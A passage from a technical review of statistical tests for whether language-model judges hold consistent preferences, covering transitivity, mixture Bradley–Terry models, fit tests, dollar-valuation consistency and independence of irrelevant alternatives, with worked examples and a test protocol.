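3. They simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data.
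4. They count how often the simulated shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

They applied this to seven open-weight language models and four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine survey), which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The test rejected a single scale for nearly all combinations of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and each order of presentation separately.

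These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' low cycle rates. A cycle requires a majority to point the wrong way, while strong stochastic transitivity is violated even when the majority points the right way but is too small, such as 80% instead of 88%. The two studies also used different models and items. Mazeika and colleagues' lowest rates come from the largest models and a varied list of outcomes, while the open-weight models here had at most 35 billion parameters and compared similar items. The test can also detect violations too small to matter. The average shortfall beyond what chance would produce ranged from 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

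The simulation is also approximate, because it assumes that choice frequencies depend on differences in Borda count. Suppose 48 options have scores near 0 and two others have scores of 5 and 10. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two high options differ in Borda count by 0.027, and the higher-scoring one wins 99% of the time. Two options near 0 whose scores differ by 0.11 have the same difference in Borda count, but the higher-scoring one wins only 53% of the time. No single function of the difference in Borda count can predict both frequencies. The approximation works best when the scores are close together.

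A more important limit concerns the noise. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single scale only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. Take three options with means of 2, 1 and 0 and independent normal noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then

$$p_{AB} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{0.14}\right) \approx 100\%, \qquad p_{BC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 54\%, \qquad p_{AC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{10}\right) \approx 58\%.$$

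The condition requires A to beat C almost every time, so the condition fails by about 42 points, even though all three options have a definite place on one scale. Chawla and colleagues name Mazeika and colleagues' model as an example of the approach they reject, but the test doesn't rule out that model because the model gives every outcome its own variance.

### Mixtures of several scales

Chawla and colleagues offer another explanation for the violations. A language model learns from text by millions of authors with conflicting values, so its answers may come from several preference orders, each of them consistent. Such a mixture can even produce cycles. If a judge follows the orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time each, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

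In their *mixture Bradley–Terry model*, the judge draws one of several scales for each answer, using scale $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Each scale has its own scores $u_{ik}$ and its own rate of coin tosses $\alpha_k$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(u_{ik}-u_{jk})\right].$$

The fit allows up to five scales, or components, and the researchers summarise how many it uses by

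$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big),$$

which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For people's answers to the Moral Machine, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, so $k_{\text{eff}}$ was about 2.6. The largest component spares children and pregnant women, and the next spares law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

For language models, the count ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. The table shows some of these counts alongside the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, minus the shortfall expected by chance. Each shortfall is the median over eight combinations of wording and order.

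| Language model | Task | Excess shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Moral Machine | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B | City populations | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral Machine | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | City populations | 1.7 | 2.99 |

Large violations don't always come with several components. OLMo 3 7B violates the condition more on half-lives than on city populations, yet the fit gives one component for half-lives and almost five for populations. When there is only one component, something other than a mixture must cause the violations, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate. Counts close to five are unreliable because the fit allowed no more than five components, and in simulations it recovered five less well than four or fewer.

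Still, the mixture predicted answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases, so its better fit is not limited to the data used to fit it. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

Several components don't necessarily reflect several systems of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that their statistical model can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated between options.

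Wasson and colleagues tested a much broader hypothesis, that any mixture of orders could produce the choice probabilities. Whenever a judge's order puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. Both of the first two hold in at least a share $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$ of the answers, so every mixture must satisfy

$$p_{AC} \ge p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1.$$

For example, if the first two percentages are 73% and 88%, the third must be at least 61%. For up to five options, checking this inequality for every set of three is enough. For seven options, the researchers listed all 5,040 orders and used a linear program to look for weights on these orders that reproduce the 21 probabilities. The test allows unequal and correlated noise, because adding noise to the scores always yields some order, so the example with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10 passes.

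Only 13 of the 60 moral tests passed, though 36 had a single majority order. This counts against both the mixture explanation and unequal noise. But the test allows hardly any error. If a model picks A over B and B over C with 99.9% probability each, it must pick A over C with at least 99.8% probability, so 99% would fail.

Pooling may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. After averaging over all twelve tests, four of the five models passed. Wasson and colleagues point out that an average of probabilities that each fit a mixture is also a mixture, so averaging can turn failures into a pass but never the reverse. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders of presentation, so some of their components may reflect how the question was presented. Developers can check this by fitting the mixture separately for each wording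 and seeing whether the same components appear.

### Goodness-of-fit tests

Even if the percentages satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the Bradley–Terry curve may be wrong, and with it the sizes of the differences in utility. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether a particular curve $F$ fits, so that

$$P(i \succ j) = F(u_i - u_j)$$

for some set of scores. Choosing the logistic curve for $F$ tests the Bradley–Terry model, and choosing the normal curve tests a Thurstone model with equal variances.

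The test splits the answers about each pair into two halves. Developers fit the scores to one half and use them to predict the other. If $Z$ of the $k$ remaining answers favour option $i$, and the fitted scores predict a probability of $F$, the pair contributes

$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} + F^2 - 2F\,\frac{Z}{k}.$$

On average, this equals the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities. Squaring the difference between $Z/k$ and $F$ would give too large a value, because the result would include sampling noise as well as any lack of fit.

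Suppose one half of the answers about the outage notices predicts that the judge will pick A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 90%. In the other half, the judge makes these picks 10, 9 and 7 times out of 10. The three pairs contribute 0.04, 0.03 and 0.017, for a total of 0.087. If the judge had instead made these picks 8, 7 and 9 times, matching the predictions exactly, the total would be −0.051. The total can be negative because the formula subtracts the expected noise, and here the predictions fit the answers better than noise would normally allow.

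To decide whether a total is too large, developers simulate many datasets from models that follow the curve exactly, compute the total for each, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. Makur and Singh did this with random splits of votes from Chatbot Arena. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of the chatbots with the most votes, and around 60% did for a group of 21. Logistic and normal curves gave similar results, and they suggest that a single scale works well for groups of about nine.

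The larger group, with 21 chatbots, may fail partly because the test is more sensitive there. If every pair of $n$ options has $k$ answers, the smallest error in the probabilities that the test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so four times as many answers per pair let it detect errors half as large. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show that the 21 chatbots fit the model worse than the nine do.

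The choice of pairs limits what any such test can find. If developers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, they can always choose scores that reproduce both percentages exactly. Only closed loops of comparisons, such as all three pairs among A, B and C, can show that the model doesn't fit, so developers should include many of them.

The mathematical guarantees hold only for models that assume the same noise for every option. Developers who fit a separate variance for each option can still follow the same steps, using their own model's predictions and simulating the threshold from that model.

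### Asking for the same difference in two ways

An agent booking a flight for someone may ask a language model how much that person would pay for each option. The answers are in dollars, so they should have definite sizes without any assumption about noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the answers were consistent with one another.

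The language model first reads a short description of the user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." It then answers one of two kinds of question:

- An *item question* asks for the most the user would pay for an item $x$. The answer should be the item's utility in dollars, $U(x)$.
- An *offer-pair question* describes item $x$ at price $p$ and item $y$ at price $q$. It asks how much to add to $q$ to make the user indifferent between the two offers.

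If paying a dollar always costs the user one unit of utility, the answer $r$ to an offer-pair question satisfies $U(y) - (q + r) = U(x) - p$, so

$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

In the *cross-format test*, the researchers compare the answer to the offer-pair question with the answer implied by what the user would pay for each option and what it costs. Suppose a user would pay $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and $450 for flight Y, which costs $380. X leaves the user $100 better off and Y $70, so the answer for Y relative to X should be −$30. An answer of +$20 would be off by $50 and would make Y the preferred flight instead of X.

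The *path test* uses only offer-pair questions. It compares the direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer. Answers can fail this test even if they all agree on the order. For example, if B is $10 better than A, C is $10 better than B, and C is $5 better than A, the order from worst to best is always A, B, C, but the route through B makes C $20 better than A instead of $5. A single set of utilities can fit all the answers only if the differences around every closed loop add up to zero.

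Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times, for 4,500 calls per model. The questions used nine user descriptions, three for each type of purchase, and allowed 96 path comparisons and 48 cross-format comparisons per model. The table shows how often the two results in a comparison differed significantly, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. A reversal means that the two results supported opposite choices and that both intervals excluded zero.

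| Model | Path test: rejected | Path test: reversed | Cross-format test: rejected | Cross-format test: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 4% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 1% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 0% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 0% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Answers are more consistent within one question format than across formats. Two agents serving the same user would therefore sometimes buy different things if one used item questions and the other used offer-pair questions.

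The researchers also tested all the questions for each user description together. They let each item's utility vary freely and chose the utilities that best fit the average answers. They then simulated answers that had the same noise but agreed with these utilities on average, and checked whether the real answers fit worse than the simulated ones. After a correction for testing nine descriptions, five models failed the test for all nine and Qwen failed for four.

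Qwen's lower rejection rates don't mean that its answers are more consistent. For one description of an apartment hunter who wants a low rent, its typical misfit was $67, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$). Claude Opus 4.8's was only $28, but with $p < 0.001$. If all answers have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared misfit $T^2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T^2] = \frac{Q-m}{Q}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c=1}^{Q}\delta_c^2,$$

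where $Q$ is the number of questions, $m$ the number of utilities that the fit determines, $n$ the number of answers per question and $\delta_c$ the lasting disagreement on question $c$. More answers shrink the first part but not the second. Noisy answers make the first part large and lasting disagreement harder to detect.

The typical misfit was 2–6% of the average price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. The hotel questions used extreme contrasts, with ratings from 0.5 to 5 stars and prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. The fit also had only three utilities to adjust to match 23 hotel questions, compared with 19 for 38 flight questions. The larger misfit therefore doesn't show that language models are worse at judging hotels.

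Small errors can also add up. In an extra experiment, the researchers changed one feature, such as the length of a flight, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. GPT-OSS 120B's average error grew from 8% of the price with 2 steps to 36% with 16. All six models had larger errors with 8 or 16 steps than with 2, but the experiment covered only four paths.

The audit doesn't compare the language models with people. People's statements about what they would pay also depend on how the question is worded, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they stand in for. The audit also can't show which question gives the better answer, because nobody asked the users.

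Its other main assumption is that utility is linear in money. A consistent person can fail the cross-format test if each extra dollar they pay lowers their utility more than the last. Suppose paying $p$ dollars lowers someone's utility by $p^2$ units, and they would pay at most $400 for hotel room X and $500 for room Y. The rooms cost $100 and $300. Subtracting prices makes X better by $100. But they gain $400^2 - 100^2 = 150{,}000$ units from X and $500^2 - 300^2 = 160{,}000$ from Y, so they prefer Y and would still prefer it if it cost up to about $16 more. This could explain some of the misfit for expensive hotels, but it is less likely to when the prices are close together and small relative to the user's budget.

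### What to do after a failure

With enough answers, these tests will reject almost any scale, so developers should first compare the size of the misfit with the differences that matter for their decision. Claude Opus 4.8's typical misfit for flights was $17, so its scale is precise enough for choosing between two flights that differ by $100 in value to the user, but not between two that differ by $10.

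If a few options cause most of the violations, developers can rewrite or drop them. A vague description may mean different things in different comparisons. A judge may also lack a fact, as DeepSeek-R1 14B did about Denver, and supplying the fact is better than modelling the confusion. After any change, developers need to test with fresh answers, because removing the options with the worst fit improves the results even if the violations were due to chance. Dropping options also doesn't help an agent that will have to choose among them.

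When the majority choices form an order but the percentages violate strong stochastic transitivity, a model with separate noise variances is worth trying before a mixture. Developers can keep whichever model better predicts held-out pairs. A mixture gives them several scales to weigh against each other, as they would have with separate groups of people. If each component matches a recognisable situation, such as advice to a child or to an expert, developers can fit one scale for each situation and avoid having to weigh them.

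They can also model the pairs directly, without giving each option a single score. A network can take two options and return the probability that the judge prefers the first. A simpler version gives each option a score $u_i$ and two further numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(u_i - u_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\big).$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of everything in the brackets, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three options have equal scores, and their points $(a_i, b_i)$ are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. The extra term is then $\sin 120° \approx 0.87$ for each neighbouring pair, so every option beats the next one 70% of the time, a cycle that no single score per option could reproduce.

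Such a model can predict choices, but like Nash learning, it provides no utilities for weighing gambles. It is also slower to use, since ranking 1,000 candidates by their average win rate takes 499,500 comparisons instead of 1,000 scores.

If the order of the options is stable but the sizes of the utility differences are not, developers should report only the order. Makur and Singh mention the Mallows model as an alternative to a Thurstone scale. It assigns lower probability to rankings that differ more from one central ranking, so it describes noisy rankings without assigning utilities. Where cycles remain, developers can treat the options in each cycle as tied and keep the rest of the order.

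An agent can still make some risky choices knowing only how it ranks the outcomes. If one rewrite of the faulty module has a 30% chance of working, another has a 20% chance, and both leave the service equally broken when they fail, the agent should pick the first, however much better a working service is than a broken one.

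## Testing whether scores depend on the options shown together

The judges in the tests so far mostly saw two options at a time, but agents often work with longer lists. An agent might show a language model five repair plans and ask which is best, or ask for a probability for each. In this section, the option set is all the options the judge sees in one question. If adding a fifth plan changes how the judge compares the first two, the utility difference between those two depends on the option set as well as on the two plans.

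### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Luce's choice axiom extends the Bradley–Terry model to option sets of any size. Each option $i$ has a positive strength $v_i$, and the judge picks it from the set $S$ with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

Suppose a judge picks option $i$ from a list with probability $v_i / \sum_j v_j$, where the option's strength $v_i = e^{u_i}$ depends on its score $u_i$. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If repair plans A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 3, their strengths are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so they should get 4%, 11% and 84% of the choices when shown together. The odds of B over A are 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is on the list, because the sum in the denominator cancels. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Answers about pairs can't test it, so developers have to show the judge the same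 two options with and without a third.

Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and transport researchers know his counterexample as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. IIA requires the odds of car to blue bus to stay at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally good, each option must then get a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers switch to a bus. We would instead expect half of all commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

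The log-odds of car against blue bus then rise by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the log-odds of car against both buses together don't change. Under Luce's axiom, the first log-odds stay the same and the second fall by 0.69. Measuring both changes therefore shows how a judge treats a copy.

Adding a copy of an option can also change which option ranks first. If 60% of commuters prefer the bus and 40% prefer the car, adding an identical second bus leaves each bus with 30%, so the car ranks first. An agent that picks the most probable plan from a list can make the same mistake when two entries describe the same plan.

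### Similarity, attraction and compromise

People's choices depend on the option set in other ways too. Suppose somebody is choosing between laptop X, which costs $600 and runs for 8 hours, and laptop Y, which costs $900 and runs for 14. The table shows three laptops that a shop could add.

| Added laptop | Name of the effect | Typical change in people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| $880, 13.7 hours | Similarity | It takes buyers mainly from Y |
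| $1,000, 12 hours | Attraction | Y gains, because it beats the new laptop on both counts and X doesn't |
| $1,300, 18 hours | Compromise | Y gains, because it is now in the middle |

Amos Tversky described the similarity effect in 1972. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, and Itamar Simonson the compromise effect in 1989. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls the option added to produce the attraction or compromise effect a decoy, and uses decoys to test whether language models that imitate particular people can predict those people's purchases. According to *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), the compromise effect is stronger when people can't decline to choose. Developers who force a language model to name an option should therefore check for this effect, although the evidence comes from people.

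The attraction effect is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a utility scale. In a random utility model, if Y has the highest total of score and noise among three laptops, it also has the highest among the original two, so adding a third laptop can't raise Y's share of all choices. This condition, called regularity, holds even when the noise in different scores is correlated. A model with correlated noise can therefore explain why two similar buses share their passengers, but not why a decoy makes more people buy Y, unless the decoy changes the scores themselves.

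An option's score can reasonably change when other options are added, because the new options can carry information. Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner wants neither, but takes them as a sign that the chef can be trusted with a steak. Similarly, a language model may learn something about the outage from a repair plan that mentions a corrupted database. Developers can test the effect of the list alone by putting all such facts in the question from the start.

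### Statistical tests

Economists usually can't make commuters choose again with one option missing. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test in 1984 that works around this. It applies to models that compute utility from features such as cost and travel time:

1. Fit the model to everybody's choices among all the options.
2. Remove one option and everybody who chose it, and fit the model again.
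3. Compare the coefficients from the two fits.

If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients, and the second is merely less precise. For a single coefficient $\beta$, the test statistic is

$$H = \frac{(\hat\beta_{\text{subset}} - \hat\beta_{\text{all}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_{\text{subset}}) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_{\text{all}})}.$$

Suppose the coefficient for cost is −0.50 with a standard error of 0.08 in the full data, and −0.80 with a standard error of 0.17 without the bus passengers. Then $H = 0.09/0.0225 = 4.0$, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects IIA. The two coefficients could also differ because the model omits something important, such as comfort. The test has no power if the model gives each option one free score and everybody saw the same list, because removing the bus passengers leaves the ratio of drivers to train passengers unchanged.

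Developers who use a language model as the judge can test this directly by deleting an option and asking again. But Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any general test of IIA with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Ten options form 1,013 sets of two or more, twenty form over a million, and a violation could involve any of them. This limit applies to tests that must catch every possible violation. Checking whether a paraphrase or an obviously bad plan changes one particular comparison takes far less data.

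### The Jev study

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) is the most thorough experiment of this kind on an AI system. It tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting data. They made 299,463 calls to version 1.13.0, including 15,000 at the end to check whether the model's behaviour had drifted.

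The task was to classify texts. Two of the datasets contain short requests, sorted into 77 banking topics (BANKING77) or 150 more general ones (CLINC150), and the third contains news articles. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the wrong label that Jev found most probable. They asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third. For a message asking why a new card hasn't come, the first two labels might be "card arrival" and "delivery estimate". The added label was one of five kinds:

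- a label from an unrelated domain, such as a news topic
- a random label from the same dataset
- the label most similar to the right one
- the label most similar to the wrong one
- a paraphrase of the wrong label, such as "expected delivery date"

The outcome was $L$, the log-odds of the right label against the wrong one, measured in the same units as Bradley–Terry utilities. Because Jev rounds probabilities to 0.01 and often returns zero, the researchers added 0.005 to both probabilities before dividing. They tried all six orders of the three labels and measured shifts only on the 647 texts for which both original labels had a probability of at least 5%.

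Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same question, so $L$ will differ between two option sets even if the added label has no effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every option set twice. If $\Delta L$ is the difference between the set with three labels and the set with two, and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs of each set, they computed

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2}.$$

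On average, $(\Delta L)^2$ equals the squared true shift plus the noise variances of both measurements. The squared difference between two runs of one set averages twice that set's noise variance, so half of it estimates the variance. Subtracting the estimates for both sets from $(\Delta L)^2$ gives $y$, an estimate of the squared true shift. For example, if $\Delta L$ is 0.30 and the repeats differ by 0.20 for one set and 0.10 for the other, then $y = 0.09 - 0.02 - 0.005 = 0.065$. The value for one text can be negative, so the researchers averaged $y$ over all texts before taking the square root. They confirmed with simulated data that subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the shift would have overstated the effect.

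The table shows this typical shift for the two datasets of requests, and the average shift in each direction. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the right label. The typical noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17.

| Added label | Typical shift (BANKING77 / CLINC150) | Average shift, added label last | Average shift, added label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
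| Random | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

All ten typical shifts were statistically significant. The most surprising came from the unrelated labels, which received at most 0.1% of the probability but moved the odds between the other two labels by 0.20 or more. These odds wouldn't have moved if Jev gave each label a fixed strength and then made the probabilities add up to 1, so the strengths must depend on the list of labels. Replacing the labels with neutral names and moving their text into a description didn't remove the effect.

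The label most similar to the wrong label took probability mainly from the wrong label, as the similarity effect predicts. The effect also predicts that the label most similar to the right label would lower the right label's probability, but it didn't. The study found no attraction effect either, but it wasn't a strong test for one because the similar labels weren't worse in every respect, as a decoy should be.

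These shifts are large enough to matter for uses that depend on the exact probability, but mostly too small to change the top choice. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into 63% or 76%. Across all the BANKING77 texts, repeating the same question changed the top choice about 1% of the time, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed it 5–6% of the time, and adding a paraphrase changed it 15% of the time.

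For the paraphrase, the researchers compared the average probabilities with both ways of treating a copy:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| After, if Luce's axiom holds | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, if the paraphrase is a perfect substitute | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| After, observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right label kept nearly all its probability, as the car does when a second bus is added. But the two versions of the wrong label didn't split that label's share equally, and for a quarter of the texts the paraphrase scored higher than the original. Jev therefore treats a paraphrase as an imperfect substitute for the original.

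Longer lists produced larger shifts. The researchers kept each text and its two labels, and gradually extended the list to 255 labels. A shift of 1 changes a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. With unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 for a list of 4 to 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. With labels from the same dataset (and unrelated ones once those ran out), it reached 0.80. The unrelated labels also shifted the odds away from the right label and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding other questions to the same request had no measurable effect on the answer.

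The options in this study are class labels, and each text has a correct one, so the log-odds measure Jev's confidence that a label is correct, not how much anyone wants it. The sizes and directions of the shifts apply only to one version of one model on this kind of task, and only to the roughly one in four texts where both labels were plausible. A language model, not a person, checked the materials and recomputed the main results. For work on preferences, the study provides a design, a correction for noise, and a reason to suspect any judge that reads all the options together.

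### Scoring together or separately

The simplest remedy is to ask about each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question for every label and used the probability of "yes" as its score. Adding labels then changed the log ratio of two scores by at most 0.02. But choosing the label with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 labels, it was 69.3% accurate instead of 84.9%. This may be because several labels can fit a message reasonably well, and asking about one label at a time doesn't require the model to distinguish between them.

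Two other systems show opposite extremes of the same trade-off. Kev-4B scores every label separately and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a label typically shifted its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. But the paraphrase took a large part of the right label's probability, which is close to the absurd result of the two buses. As unrelated labels were added to bring the lists to 255, Kev-4B's accuracy on the contested texts fell from 75% to 58%, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, by listing all the labels in a prompt and reading off the probability of each name. One added label shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10.

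IIA is desirable for scores but not always for choice probabilities. A reward model's score for a draft doesn't depend on what other drafts exist. If a developer uses Luce's formula to turn those scores into the share of customers who would choose each draft, ten near-copies of a mediocre draft will seem to attract most customers. To avoid this, developers can keep the separate scores but merge the copies before computing shares.

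### Added options in preference questions

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested IIA with options that have no correct answer. They asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. If $D$ is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, their index is

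$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 if nothing changes and falls towards 0 as the change grows. The average index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). By contrast, all twelve models always gave the better portfolio the higher probability when it had both a higher return and a lower risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. The order of the portfolios was much more stable than the sizes of the differences between them, which are exactly what a cardinal scale needs.

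The index depends on the unit of each model's scale. Buchanan and Foster estimated that one extra percentage point of expected return adds between 0.04 (Llama 3.1 (8B)) and 1.48 (Gemma 4) to the log-odds. The table below converts six of the average indices into shifts in log-odds, then divides these by the estimates. The conversion is rough. For example, if the shift varies between menus, its average size is larger than the third column suggests.

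| Model | Index | Shift in log-odds | Equivalent in percentage points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

Llama has the best index only because all its preferences are weak. In units of return, adding the portfolio shifts Llama's comparisons more than twice as much as Gemma's. The last column is more useful to developers who want to know how far a decision might change, because the unit of the log-odds is arbitrary.

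Chance also lowers the index for some models. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the open-weight models, but they had to estimate those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models from 50 repeated answers for each list of three portfolios. Even if a pair is tied and the added option has no effect, comparing two sets of 50 answers gives an average index of about 0.84. The index has no correction like the one in the Jev study. Sampling can't explain the low values for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, which stayed low under two other wordings of the question (0.26 and 0.28 for Gemma, 0.45 and 0.48 for Qwen).

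Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both the violations of IIA and a tendency to favour one of two identical portfolios. They report that the two failures are strongly correlated, but the correlation between the two indices across their twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite nearly always favours one position when the portfolios are identical, yet has one of the highest IIA indices.

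They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8B) so that its log-odds matched a chosen utility function, once for a nearly risk-neutral investor and once for a more cautious one. When they trained only on pairs, the IIA index fell to 0.355 and 0.587, partly because the models now had much stronger preferences, but the shift in percentage points of return shrank from 4.2 to about 2.1 and 1.3. When they also penalised changes caused by a dominated third portfolio (among other inconsistencies), the index rose to 0.948 and 0.800, and the shifts fell to about 0.1 and 0.6 points. The test used new menus but the same kind of added portfolio as the training, so it doesn't show that a paraphrase or a decoy would be harmless.

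### A design that can't isolate the effect

Comparing questions that happen to have short or long option lists is easy because existing benchmarks already contain both. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, measured how often models changed their answer across eight presentations of the same question, most of them with the options in a different order. Jev changed its answer on 21–22% of the legal exam questions with 4 options and on 68–74% of those with 32.

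The two groups contain different questions, and those with 32 options may be harder. Song and colleagues point this out and say that their groups can't show the effect of adding wrong answers to a fixed question. When they pooled the legal questions with those from a second benchmark, Jev's rate went up and down between 4 and 10 options instead of rising steadily. The Jev study avoided comparing different questions by extending the list of options for one text at a time, so every longer list contained the shorter ones.

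### A test protocol

Developers can test their own judge, whether a person or a language model, in six steps:

1. **Choose the base pairs.** Most should be nearly tied, because that is where a shift changes choices. A shift of 0.5 raises a choice rate of 50% to 62%, but one of 99% only to 99.4%. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that cues about the purpose of a purchase had less influence on language models' choices when the models were more certain without them. A few lopsided pairs are still useful for checking large utility differences.
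2. **Write the added options.** For the repair plans, these could be an unrelated action, a plan worse than both, a plan similar to each, a paraphrase of each, a decoy that is worse than only one of them, and an extreme plan that puts one of them in the middle. To test longer lists, developers should extend the same list up to the longest one that the agent will use.
3. **Use all orders.** There are two orders for a pair and six for three options. For longer lists, a random sample will do. Developers should compute the log-odds for each order and then average them. Repeating one order isn't enough: with eight calls per question, Song and colleagues found that Jev changed its answer on about 26 percentage points more of the questions when the order varied than when it stayed the same.
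4. **Repeat every question.** If the judge returns probabilities, two runs of each option set are enough to estimate the noise. If it only names an option, each set needs many more answers. For one pair near 50%, detecting a shift of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 700 answers per option set that name one of the two original options. Developers should mix all the questions at random and repeat some at the end to check for drift.
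5. **Set the largest acceptable shift in advance.** It should come from the decision. With utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the agent tries the rewrite if its chance of success exceeds 33%. If the difference between the rollback and the rewrite changes by 0.5 in either direction, this threshold moves to 29% or 40%. A limit of 0.5 is therefore acceptable only if the agent will rarely face chances in that range.
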